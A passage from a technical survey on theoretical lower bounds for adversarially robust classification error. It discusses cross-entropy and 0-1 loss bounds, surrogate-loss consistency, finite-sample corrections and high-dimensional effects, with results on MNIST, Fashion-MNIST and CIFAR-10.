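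Pydi and Jog tried to get more informative bounds by adding Gaussian noise to the images, as some training methods do. With enough noise, the bound for cats and dogs at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. But the noise had a standard deviation equal to half the average distance between a cat image and a dog image. From the distances above, this must be at least about 5 for every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Even without an adversary, this much noise would cause an error of 16% in telling apart two images at the average distance. The bound is correct for the noisy images, but we can learn very little from it about photographs without noise.

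### Choosing a budget

These bounds take little enough compute to guide the choice of a budget before training, as García Trillos and colleagues hoped. The distances between images don't depend on the budget, so a program can measure them once and reuse them for every value of $\varepsilon$. Finding the largest budget at which $V_n$ is zero doesn't require a linear program, because two images with different labels start to conflict when the budget reaches half the distance between them in the usual norms.

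The bounds are most useful for ruling out budgets that are too large. García Trillos and colleagues regard an unavoidable error of 20% as extremely high and a sign that the budget should be smaller. By that standard, an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5 is too large for the digits 1, 4 and 7. At such budgets the bound can also show that an attack is weak. If an attack produced an error of 10% on the full training set for those digits, it would have missed at least 15.87% of the images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the bound is zero, so it can't show that any attack is weak.

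A low bound does not show that a budget is suitable. For cats and horses, $V_n$ was essentially zero at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, where training was already close to failing. People training CIFAR-10 networks therefore still have to choose $\varepsilon$ by considering what an attacker could realistically change and training networks at several budgets to see how much accuracy they lose.

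## Lower bounds for cross-entropy and other training losses

The bounds so far apply to the 0-1 loss, but researchers usually train networks on cross-entropy. To tell how much further a network's training loss could fall, we need the lowest robust cross-entropy that any classifier can reach. We write $V_{\text{ce}}$ for this value and $V_{01}$ for the lowest robust 0-1 loss.

Any lower bound on $V_{01}$ is also a lower bound on $V_{\text{ce}}$. If a classifier gives the true label a probability of $v$, then

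$$1-v \;\le\; -\log v .$$

The inequality holds at the worst point of every ball, so it also holds for the averages and for the best classifier. The two sides are equal only at $v=1$. At $v=0.5$ they are 0.5 and 0.69, and the gap grows without limit as $v$ approaches 0, so the bound can be very loose.

Because $-\log$ is convex, the average of $-\log v$ is at least $-\log$ of the average $v$. The average worst-case $v$ is the robust accuracy, which can't exceed $1-V_{01}$. This gives a better bound, $V_{\text{ce}}\ge-\log(1-V_{01})$.

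### The same conflicts with logarithms

For a finite dataset, we can compute $V_{\text{ce}}$ exactly by changing one line of the linear program for the 0-1 loss:

$$V_{\text{ce}} \;=\; \min_q\; \sum_v -p_v\log q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q\ge 0,\;\; Bq\le 1.$$

As before, $q_v$ is the classifier's worst-case probability for the true label of example $v$, so its worst-case cross-entropy on $v$ is $-\log q_v$. The constraints describe which values of $q$ a classifier can achieve, and they don't depend on the loss. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) proved this for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, and García Trillos and García Trillos proved it for any number of classes.

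If two equally likely examples conflict, their values of $q$ add up to at most 1. The sum of their logarithms is largest when both are 1/2, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is $\log 2$. If three equally likely examples from different classes can all reach one point, the best values are all 1/3 and the lowest possible cross-entropy is $\log 3$.

| Conflicts, with all examples equally likely | $V_{01}$ | $-\log(1-V_{01})$ | $V_{\text{ce}}$ |
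|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples that can meet | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three examples, any two can meet but not all three | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three examples, all can meet at one point | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| One pig that can meet any of three airliners | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the best classifier for the 0-1 loss is robust on the three airliners but not on the pig. Its cross-entropy would be infinite, because it gives the pig's true label a probability of zero. The best classifier for cross-entropy has $q=1/4$ for the pig and $q=3/4$ for each airliner.

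$V_{\text{ce}}$ is on a different scale from an error rate. It is at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or 0.69 with two classes and 2.30 with ten, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability has that cross-entropy whatever the adversary does. If no examples conflict, every $q_v$ can be 1 and both optimal values are zero. Switching to cross-entropy therefore can't make the bound informative for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255.

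### Bounds from the adversary's plan

If the adversary commits to a plan, the best classifier outputs the true probability of each label given the altered input. Its cross-entropy is the conditional entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains after we see the altered input. The conditional entropy under any plan is therefore a lower bound on $V_{\text{ce}}$.

A plan that is optimal for the 0-1 loss may give a poor bound on cross-entropy. With one pig and three airliners, the adversary can force a 0-1 error of 1/4 by always merging the pig with the same airliner. Half the data then has even odds and the class of the rest is certain, so the conditional entropy is $\tfrac12\log 2=0.35$. If the adversary instead sends the pig to each of its three meeting points equally often, the odds at every point are three to one in favour of the airliner. The 0-1 error is still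 1/4, but the conditional entropy is 0.56, which equals $V_{\text{ce}}$. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves that with two classes, a plan that is optimal for cross-entropy is always optimal for the 0-1 loss too.

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same shift is optimal for both the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy. In the earlier $\ell_2$ example, where the mean had length 2 and the budget was 1, the adversary raises the lowest possible cross-entropy from 0.06 to 0.36.

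### Two-class datasets and trained networks

General-purpose convex solvers are slow on datasets with many conflicts, so Bhagoji and colleagues designed a faster algorithm for two classes, called OptProb. It first guesses that all examples of a class have the same $q$, equal to that class's share of the data. A linear program then either proves the guess optimal or splits the examples into two groups. Examples of one class should have a higher $q$ than the guess in the first group and a lower $q$ in the second. The algorithm repeats the procedure on each group.

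Suppose there are two pigs and two airliners, all equally likely, and only the first pig and the first airliner conflict. The first guess is $q=1/2$ for every example. The linear program separates the second airliner, which gets $q=1$. The guess for the remaining group is then 2/3 for each pig and 1/3 for the airliner. A second split separates the second pig, which also gets $q=1$, and leaves the conflicting pair with 1/2 each. The cross-entropy is $\tfrac12\log2\approx0.35$.

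OptProb was up to 3,000 times faster than the general solver. On CIFAR-10, the general solver took more than 10,000 seconds at every $\ell_2$ budget above 5.6.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied OptProb to 5,000 training images each of classes 3 and 7, the same classes as in their 2019 study. The bound stayed at zero up to an $\ell_2$ budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. They then trained a network called ResNet-18 and used AutoAttack to measure its cross-entropy under attack. These are the results on the Fashion-MNIST training images:

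| $\ell_2$ budget | Lower bound | Adversarial training | Training on clipped soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

Soft labels replace the usual training labels with the optimal classifier's probabilities. Bhagoji and colleagues clipped them so that the true class's probability never fell below a set minimum. Training on the clipped labels closed about half of the gap at a budget of 4.6 and nearly two thirds at 5.0. TRADES did worse than ordinary adversarial training at these large budgets, although earlier studies had found it more robust at smaller ones.

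The true gaps may be larger, because the attack may not have found the worst-case changes to the images. In the same paper, a larger network, ResNet-50, had a cross-entropy of 0.387 under attack at a budget of 5.0, below the lower bound of 0.401. If both figures are for the same images, the attack underestimated the worst-case cross-entropy by at least 0.014 on average. This is plausible, since AutoAttack stops working on an image once the network misclassifies it, even if another permitted change would raise the cross-entropy further.

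Some networks were far from optimal. On MNIST at a budget of 3, where the bound is about zero, a network with standard ReLU neurons had a training loss of 0.106. Networks with ELU and tanh neurons had losses of 1.06 and 13.0, worse than the 0.69 from giving both classes equal probability. On CIFAR-10, training at a budget of 1 reached the optimal loss of 0 on the training images, but the loss on test images was about 1.

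Bhagoji and colleagues found that networks were further from the optimum in 0-1 loss than in cross-entropy. They argue that the choice of training loss can't be the only cause of the 0-1 gap, because training also fails to minimise the cross-entropy. That inference is sound, but the two gaps are hard to compare in size because the losses have different scales.

### More classes and other losses

García Trillos and García Trillos extend the reformulation to any loss that is convex in the classifier's probabilities. We can think of each example $v$ as having a limit $t_v$ on its worst-case loss. The limits are achievable if, at every point where examples can meet, some list of probabilities keeps the loss of each of those examples within its limit. The optimal value is the lowest achievable average of the limits. For cross-entropy, the condition for each conflict is $\sum_v e^{-t_v}\le 1$,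 which is the earlier constraint with $q_v=e^{-t_v}$. The result also covers losses that depend on the probabilities of the wrong labels, such as the quadratic loss.

They pay particular attention to a family of losses between 0-1 and cross-entropy, the $\alpha$-logarithmic losses:

$$\ell_\alpha \;=\; \frac{1-v^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the loss is the 0-1 loss, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. The loss never falls as $\alpha$ rises, so the optimal value for any $\alpha$ below 1 is a valid lower bound on $V_{\text{ce}}$. If an adversary can make four equally common classes identical, the optimal value is 0.75 at $\alpha=0$, 1.17 at $\alpha=0.75$ and 1.39 for cross-entropy. For $\alpha$ below 1, the best classifier may assign some labels zero probability. The solver ran much faster when it started from a slightly altered solution for a smaller $\alpha$.

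In their first experiment, they drew 20 points for each of three classes from overlapping Gaussian distributions in the plane. The optimal loss rose with both the budget and $\alpha$ until the adversary could confuse all the classes completely. At a budget of 1, the best classifiers for 0-1 loss and cross-entropy gave similar probabilities for most points, and these probabilities differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between classes.

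The second experiment used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.75 and 1. The program included only conflicts among at most two or three classes, and the choice between two and three made little difference at small budgets. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the bound rose in steps because many pairs of images are at nearly the same distance.

At large $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy ($\alpha=1$) within its iteration limit, so there are no cross-entropy results at those budgets. An unfinished run gives only an upper bound on $V_{\text{ce}}$, as any allowed $q$ does, so it can't replace the missing lower bound. The results for $\alpha=0.75$ are valid lower bounds and higher than those for the 0-1 loss, which is a good reason to use intermediate values of $\alpha$. García Trillos and García Trillos did not compare any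 of these bounds with trained networks.

### Low cross-entropy with high robust error

People train classifiers on cross-entropy hoping to reduce the number of errors. Theory supports this for two classes when there is no adversary, because a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible error as its cross-entropy approaches the lowest possible value. A loss with this property is called consistent, and cross-entropy can lose the property when there is an adversary.

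A classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible robust cross-entropy and still have a robust error of 100%. Li and Telgarsky (2023) give a simple example in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*. Suppose that a pig and an airliner are equally likely and that the adversary can turn each picture into the other. The lowest robust error is 1/2 and the lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.693. Suppose also that a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.501 on each unaltered picture, and gives probabilities between 0.499 and 0.501 on all other inputs. The adversary swaps the pictures, so the true label gets 0.499. The robust cross-entropy is then 0.695, but the classifier gets both pictures wrong. Moving 0.501 closer to 0.5 brings the cross-entropy closer to the optimum without changing the robust error.

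If an input is equally likely to be a pig or an airliner, either answer is wrong half the time, so small variations in the classifier's predicted probabilities around even odds are harmless without an adversary. But an adversary who can reach both inputs the classifier labels "pig" and inputs it labels "airliner" can always choose one with the wrong label.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution under attack. The usual proofs of consistency minimise the loss separately at each input, which doesn't work when the loss on one example depends on the classifier's answers at many inputs. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* then gave the exact condition. Let $\phi(t)$ be the loss when the network's score favours the true label by $t$. The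 loss is consistent for every distribution if and only if

$$\inf_t\; \tfrac12\big[\phi(t)+\phi(-t)\big] \;<\; \phi(0).$$

The condition requires that, when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets it, because the average of $\phi(t)$ and $\phi(-t)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. The $\rho$-margin loss does meet it. This loss is 1 for scores of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a score of $\rho$, and stays at 0 for higher scores. When both labels are equally likely, its expected value is 1 at a score of zero but 1/2 at any score of at least $\rho$ in absolute value.

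These results allow every measurable classifier, and less is settled for restricted families of classifiers. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argued against convex losses for linear models. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended this argument to one-layer networks and stated that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. The last claim seems to contradict the result for the $\rho$-margin loss, which is continuous. The difference probably comes from the classifiers allowed and the exact definitions used. Meunier and colleagues warn that small changes in definitions have produced contradictory papers. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proved guarantees for restricted families and more than two classes, using purpose-built smooth adversarial losses.

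### When convex losses still work

Convex losses can still be consistent for particular distributions. If the data has a probability density, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Equivalently, under some optimal attack, the altered inputs for which both classes are equally likely have probability zero. Two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with equal variance meet this condition when the perturbation budget is less than half the distance between their means, and two with the same mean and different variances meet it at every budget. Some distributions fail it at every positive budget, even though the best classifier without an adversary is unique.

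Frank calls the known failure example fairly atypical. That may be right for smooth distributions, but finite datasets can easily produce the same situation. For example, two equally likely images that conflict only with each other have even odds under the optimal attack, as the pig and the airliner do.

Li and Telgarsky propose a simple repair, which is to choose the threshold between the two labels after training. In their example, a slightly higher threshold gives both pictures the same label and lowers the robust error from 100% to the optimal 50%. For cross-entropy they prove that, with the best threshold,

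$$\text{excess robust error} \;\le\; 1.22\,\sqrt{\text{excess robust cross-entropy}},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the optimal value. An excess cross-entropy of 0.05, about the gap on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, would allow an excess error of up to 27 percentage points. A small gap in cross-entropy is therefore compatible with a large gap in 0-1 loss.

They also prove that adversarial training can bring the cross-entropy of a shallow ReLU network arbitrarily close to the optimum over all measurable classifiers. The proof assumes that training stops early, while the weights are still near their starting values, and that the attack always finds the worst input.

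### How quickly the error falls

Consistency guarantees that the error approaches its optimum as the training loss is minimized, but not how low the loss must be for the error to get close. Frank proved bounds relating the two for two-class problems, without adjusting the threshold. The bounds depend on how close the optimal attack brings the odds between the two classes to even.

In the simplest case, the best classifier has zero robust error. Under cross-entropy, every misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the robust error is at most the robust cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$.

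In the second case, the optimal attack leaves the probability of each label at least $a$ away from 1/2 at every altered input. The excess error is then at most a constant times the excess cross-entropy. The constant is about 20 for $a=1/4$, as in the example with one pig and three airliners, so an excess cross-entropy of 0.005 guarantees an excess error of at most 10 percentage points. For $a=0.05$ the constant is more than 500. Researchers don't yet know which datasets satisfy this condition, since an attack may bring label probabilities close to 1/2 even if they are far from 1/2 on clean data. Losses that are consistent for every distribution have a similar bound with no condition on the data. For the $\rho$-margin loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss.

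Frank's most general bound for convex losses requires only that the optimal classifier be essentially unique. It gets weaker as the optimal attack brings more of the data close to even odds. It proves that the error converges, but it is far too loose to use as an estimate. For cross-entropy, the bound is below 100% only when the excess cross-entropy is less than about $5\times10^{-7}$, whatever the distribution. Frank notes that some of the constants come from the method of proof, and whether the bounds can be improved is an open question.

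The simplest case applies to the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, because their optimal robust error is zero or very close to it. The argument about the loss from each mistake also works for ten classes, since a wrong answer gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2. A robust cross-entropy of 0.07 would therefore guarantee a robust error of about 10% or less on those images. If a network has a high robust error on them, its robust cross-entropy must also be far above the optimum, so inconsistency of the loss can't explain the failure.

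## What a bound from a finite sample says about new data

The bounds computed on image datasets apply to $V_n$, the optimal value for the $n$ sampled examples. For new images, the relevant number is the population value $V^*$. A high $V_n$ is good evidence that $V^*$ is high, but when $V_n$ is low, $V^*$ could be almost anything.

### Why the sample value is too low on average

Suppose the $n$ examples are independent draws from the distribution, and write $R_n(f)$ for the average worst-case loss of $f$ on them. If we fix $f$ before drawing the sample, the expectation of $R_n(f)$ is $R(f)$. But $V_n$ is the smallest value of $R_n$ over all classifiers, so it can't exceed $R_n(f)$ for any particular one. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[V_n]\le R(f)$ for every $f$, and therefore

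$$\mathbb{E}[V_n] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_f R_n(f)\Big] \;\le\; \inf_f \mathbb{E}\big[R_n(f)\big] \;=\; V^*.$$

The inequality arises because we choose the classifier for $V_n$ after seeing the sample, so it can fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose every input is the same blurred picture, equally likely to be a pig or an airliner, so that $V^*$ is 1/2. In a sample of two, $V_n$ is 0 if the labels agree and 1/2 if they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the average of $V_n$ is 1/4. The average rises to 5/16 for samples of four and about 0.46 for samples of 100.

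The expectation of $V_n$ never falls as the sample grows. Leaving out each of $n+1$ examples in turn gives $n+1$ smaller samples of size $n$. A classifier's error on the full sample is the average of its errors on the smaller samples, and its error on each smaller sample is at least that sample's optimal value. So $V_{n+1}$ is at least the average of their optimal values.

Bhagoji and colleagues saw this rise in their 2021 experiments on cross-entropy, even though the share of opposite-class pairs that conflict hardly depended on the sample size. A larger sample gives the adversary more partners to choose from for each image. If one pair in a thousand conflicts, an image has on average 0.1 conflicts with 100 images of the other class and 5 with 5,000. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, $V_n$ was 8.77% with 1,000 training images per class and 10.98% with all of them. It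 was still rising, which suggests that $V^*$ is higher than 10.98%.

### A correction for sampling error

A particular sample may have more conflicts than usual, so $V_n$ can exceed $V^*$ by chance. Under 0-1 loss, replacing one example changes $R_n(f)$ by at most $1/n$ for every classifier, so it changes $V_n$ by at most $1/n$ too. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function of independent examples with this property:

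$$\Pr\big(V_n \ge \mathbb{E}[V_n]+t\big) \;\le\; e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, solve for $t$, and use $\mathbb{E}[V_n]\le V^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^* \;\ge\; V_n-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For $\delta=0.05$ and $n=4{,}000$, the sample size in the 2019 study by Bhagoji and colleagues, the correction is about 0.019. That study fixed the number of examples from each class, but the argument still works if the population has the classes in the same proportions. If $V_n$ were 10%, we could conclude with 95% confidence that no classifier has a robust error below 8.1% on the population.

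The correction doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the complexity of any network. It also applies to truncated bounds, since they never exceed $V_n$. Someone who computes bounds at twenty budgets and wants all of them to hold at once should divide $\delta$ by twenty, which raises the correction from 0.019 to 0.027.

MNIST has 18,849 training images of the digits 1, 4 and 7, which gives a correction of 0.9 percentage points. This lowers the bound at a budget of 3 from 10.98% to 10.1%. At a budget of 2, $V_n$ is only 0.45%, so subtracting the correction gives a negative, uninformative bound. Chernoff's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.34% in this case, because it is tighter when the best classifier rarely fails.

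Cross-entropy needs a larger correction, because the loss on one example can be arbitrarily large. To limit the effect of replacing an example, we can mix the best classifier for the old sample with one that always predicts the new example's label, giving the second a weight of $1/n$. The new example's loss is then at most $\ln n$, and the losses of the others rise by at most 1 in total. The optimal value therefore changes by at most $(1+\ln n)/n$, so the correction is $1+\ln n$ times as large as for 0-1 loss. For the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of Bhagoji and colleagues, the correction is about 0.125, which reduces their lower bound at a budget of 5.0 from 0.401 to 0.276.

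All of this assumes independent examples. MNIST has many digits by the same writers, so the assumption holds only approximately there, and the effective sample size is probably smaller than the number of images. The result also covers only new images from the same source, not, for example, photographs from a different kind of camera.

### A hundred dimensions

The correction deals with a $V_n$ that is too high, but a $V_n$ that is too low is a much bigger problem. We can see how much bigger in the Gaussian model, where $V^*$ is known exactly.

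Take two equally common classes in 100 dimensions, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, identity covariance and $\|\mu\|=2$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the Gaussian formula gives $V^*=Q(1)=15.9\%$. Now draw one pig and one airliner. Their difference has mean $2\mu$ and a variance of 2 in every coordinate, so their expected squared distance is

$$\|2\mu\|^2+2\times100 \;=\; 16+200 \;=\; 216 .$$

The two examples are typically about 14.7 apart, but the adversary can merge them only if they are at most 2 apart. The probability that they are this close is roughly $10^{-67}$ to $10^{-66}$. We would need more than $10^{33}$ examples of each class to expect a single conflict, so $V_n$ is zero for any dataset anyone could collect.

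A larger budget doesn't help much. At a budget of 2, $V^*$ is already 50%, but with 2,000 examples of each class, $V_n$ would almost certainly still be zero at a budget of 4.

The adversary's best strategy in this problem is to move every pig by the same amount towards the airliners. A moved pig lands where an airliner was about as likely to appear, but a finite sample has no airliner there. The sample therefore contains none of the conflicts between pigs and airliners that make the population hard to classify. A classifier can get every sampled example right by labelling the ball around each one correctly and answering "pig" everywhere else. New examples almost never fall near those balls, so the classifier labels almost all of them "pig". Its robust error on new data is 50%, compared with 15.9% for the best linear rule.

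In one dimension the sample is much more informative. If $\mu$ is 2 and the budget is 1, $V^*$ is again 15.9%, but 7.9% of opposite-class pairs conflict, so a few thousand examples are enough for a useful bound.

Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) tested this effect with cross-entropy on Gaussian classes whose coordinates had different variances. The gap between the sample bound and the population value was small in two dimensions but large in 100, where the sampled points had no conflicts at the lower budgets. They warn that sample bounds should be used with care when the distribution is unknown, especially with few samples.

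We can get closer to the population value by restricting which classifiers we consider. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the robust error measured on a sample converges to the population error for linear classifiers, and in one dimension also for rules that assign a finite number of intervals to each class. A linear rule can't enclose each example in its own ball. In the 100-dimensional problem, the lowest robust error of any linear rule on the sample would approach 15.9% as the number of examples grew much larger than the number of coordinates. That figure is a lower bound only for linear rules. It equals $V^*$ here because a linear rule is optimal for Gaussian classes, which we know from the formula, not from the sample.

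### Central limit theorems and convergence rates

Statisticians usually want to know the size and shape of an estimate's error as well as its direction. Kim and Kwon provide the first results of this kind for the optimal robust error, in a paper dated September 2026. They had to change the adversary's problem to obtain them. In place of a fixed budget, their adversary pays a penalty that grows smoothly with the distance moved, such as

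$$c(x,x')=\left(\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p},\qquad p>1 .$$

With $p=2$, the penalty is 1/4 for moving an input by half of $\varepsilon$ and 1 for moving it by $\varepsilon$, which is the most the adversary could gain under 0-1 loss. As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches a fixed budget of $\varepsilon$. The theorems require the penalty to be continuous, symmetric and strictly convex, to grow faster than distance, and to meet a technical condition on its shape. A fixed budget fails these conditions because its penalty jumps from zero to infinity. Below, $V_n$ and $V^*$ are the optimal values of the penalised game.

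The first theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb{E}[V_n]\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance across examples of the best classifier's loss, after subtracting the adversary's penalty. If that variance were 0.1, $V_n$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.005 with 4,000 examples. The proof compares $V_n$ with the average loss that the best population classifier has on the sample. The difference between them fluctuates by less than $1/\sqrt n$, so the random part of $V_n$ behaves as if nobody had fitted a classifier to the sample at all.

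The theorem is centred at $\mathbb{E}[V_n]$, so it does not account for the bias. An interval of two standard deviations around $V_n$ would probably contain $\mathbb{E}[V_n]$, but $V^*$ could be far above both. With enough dimensions, $V_n$ could vary very little from one sample to the next and still be a very poor estimate of $V^*$.

The theorem also requires the dual problem to have a unique solution. This solution assigns each example a number, its net probability of a correct answer under attack. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes when each has a probability density on a connected region and the adversary's best plan leaves some examples unmatched. If the plan matches every example, we can add a constant to the numbers for one class and subtract it from those for the other. The new solution is also optimal but generally has a different variance, so $\sigma^2$ has no single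 value. For three or more classes, they prove that the optimal attack is unique, but the theorem still has to assume that the dual solution is unique.

Their second theorem shows that if smooth random noise is added to both the sample and the population, the optimal value for the noisy sample is normally distributed around the optimal value for the noisy population. The theorem requires smoother noise in higher dimensions and data without heavy tails.

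This removes the bias but changes the quantity being bounded. Noise cannot make the problem easier, because a classifier for clean images could always add the noise itself. The optimal value is therefore at least as high for noisy data as for clean data, so a lower bound for noisy data need not hold for clean data. Pydi and Jog's bound for noisy pictures of cats and dogs had the same limitation.

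Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier does on the population if it is optimal only for the sample. Its expected excess over $V^*$ is at most a constant times

$$n^{-1/2}\ \ (d=1),\qquad n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log(1+n)}\ \ (d=2),\qquad n^{-1/d}\ \ (d\ge 3).$$

The argument measures the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, and it also bounds the gap between $V_n$ and $V^*$. In 100 dimensions, halving this bound takes $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as much data. If the data lie close to a lower-dimensional set, that set's dimension roughly replaces $d$. With 20 dimensions, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data. These are upper bounds, so the gap could shrink faster for a particular distribution. The constant in the bound grows without limit as the penalty approaches a fixed budget, so the result doesn't carry over to the usual fixed-budget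 problem.

### When a tiny shift halves the error

Kim and Kwon use three data points to explain why they avoid fixed budgets. The points are equally likely, belong to different classes, and lie at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The adversary has a budget of 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates. It can move any of the three points to $(0,0)$, so the optimal robust error is 2/3.

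Suppose we now move the third example from $(-1,0)$ to $(-1-s,0)$, where $s>0$ is arbitrarily small. It is then at distance $2+s$ from each of the others and conflicts with neither. The first two still conflict, so the optimal error is 1/3.

Two distributions can therefore be almost identical and have very different optimal values. The optimal value is upper semicontinuous, meaning that if a sequence of distributions approaches a limit, their optimal values can stay far below the value at the limit but not far above it. Similarly, $V_n$ can be far too low on a sample, and no fixed correction repairs this.

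We can detect this kind of instability by varying the budget. In the example, raising the budget from 1 to $1+s$ restores the error of 2/3. More generally, if no data point moves by more than $s$, the optimal value for the moved data at budget $\varepsilon$ is between the values for the original data at $\varepsilon-s$ and $\varepsilon+s$. If those two values are close, rounding the pixels or compressing the images slightly can't change the optimal value much. If they are far apart, a bound computed at a single budget could change a lot after such small changes to the data.

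### Optimal rates for the worst distribution

Other work studies how well a learner can do with $n$ examples if it knows only that the distribution belongs to some broad class. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) derive the best possible rates for binary classification with an $\ell_2$ adversary. They call these rates "minimax" because the learner picks a method to minimize its error on whichever distribution in the class is worst for that method. The adversary who perturbs inputs is not part of this maximum over distributions, but is already included in the definition of the error.

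Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ is a pig. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta$ (with $\beta=1$ it has a bounded slope) and that the share of inputs with $\eta$ within $t$ of 1/2 is at most proportional to $t^\alpha$. They measure how far the robust error exceeds the Bayes error, the lowest possible error without an adversary. When $\alpha\beta<1$ and the smoothness is the same in every direction, the best rate is

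$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}\;+\;\varepsilon^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}} .$$

The first term is the error added by learning from a limited sample, and the second is the error added by the attack. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and one dimension, the rate is $n^{-1/2}+\varepsilon^{3/4}$. In 100 dimensions the first term becomes $n^{-1/68}$, so halving it takes about $3\times10^{20}$ times as much data, while the second term stays the same. If smoothness varies by direction, the first term depends on an average over directions and the second on the least smooth direction.

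The attack term comes from small regions where the more likely label changes and then changes back. If a classifier predicts the same label across such a region of width $h$, it makes extra errors in proportion to $h^{\beta+1}$. Changing the prediction inside the region avoids those errors but adds two boundaries, and the adversary can push nearby inputs across them, which adds error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The worst distributions have many regions where these two amounts of added error are equal.

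Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the worst distribution, the attack term remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly, so more data can't remove it. For that distribution, $V^*$ exceeds the Bayes error by an amount of this order. Other distributions in the same class may have a much smaller gap, so the rate isn't a lower bound on $V^*$ for any particular dataset. The proof also assumes that the data fill the whole cube of possible inputs with a density bounded away from zero, which isn't true of photographs because almost every list of 3,072 pixel values looks like noise.

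### Comparing a bound with a test error

For any classifier $f$, we can split the gap between its robust error on new data and a bound from the training images:

$$R(f)-V_n \;=\; \big[R(f)-V^*\big]+\big[V^*-V_n\big].$$

A better classifier could reduce only the first bracket. If $R(f)$ is 0.45, $V^*$ is 0.30 and $V_n$ is 0, the error appears reducible by 45 percentage points, but a better classifier could reduce it by at most 15.

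Dai and colleagues mixed the two brackets when they compared the value of 0 for the CIFAR-10 training set with a certified error of 60% from a leaderboard. Some of those 60 points may be unavoidable on new images, but we can't determine how many from the training-set value. They also compared trained networks with $V_n$ on the same training images, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

Training and test errors can differ widely. Bhagoji and colleagues' two-class CIFAR-10 networks that reached the optimal training loss at a budget of 1 had a robust accuracy just above 50% on test images, little better than guessing. At a budget of 2, it was below 50%. But on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, the training and test losses were both 0.451.

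Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that current classifiers lack robustness because they fail to generalise from their training data. If so, $V^*$ for the CIFAR-10 classes could be close to zero, and more data or a better learning method would help. But the same results could occur if $V^*$ were 0.4. The wide gaps between classes in the training set are only weak evidence for the conjecture, because the 100-dimensional Gaussian classes also have wide gaps in any sample. To raise the lower bound above zero, researchers need to make assumptions about the population, such as assumptions about its geometry or how ambiguous its labels are.

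An uncorrected bound can also make it look as if the attack in a sound evaluation missed some errors. Suppose a network has a robust error of 10% on the test images of the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 3. This is plausible even though it is below the training-set value of 10.98%, because the corrected lower bound on $V^*$ is 10.1% and an error measured on 3,145 test images has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. We can also run the linear program on the test images themselves, which gives 7.73%. No classifier can have a lower robust error on those images, so this comparison needs no correction.

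Upper bounds on $V^*$ need a similar adjustment. If nobody used the test images to choose the network, its certified error on 10,000 of them is at most 1.2 points below its certified error on new data, with 95% confidence. Adding 1.2 points to the best certified errors for CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives upper bounds on $V^*$ of 35.2% for a budget of 2/255 and 60.8% for 8/255. Researchers often tune on the test images, so the correct bounds may be slightly higher.

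## Limits estimated from concentration, label ambiguity and human errors

The lower bounds computed from CIFAR-10 images are zero at the usual budget of 8/255. Some researchers have instead looked for a positive lower bound using the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and others have used images with ambiguous labels. One group also tested how well people classify attacked images.

### How a small error region grows

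A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. An adversary can move any input within $\varepsilon$ of this region into it, so the robust error is at least the probability that an input lies in the region or within $\varepsilon$ of it. In some high-dimensional spaces, any region of moderate size lies close to most points, a property called concentration of measure.

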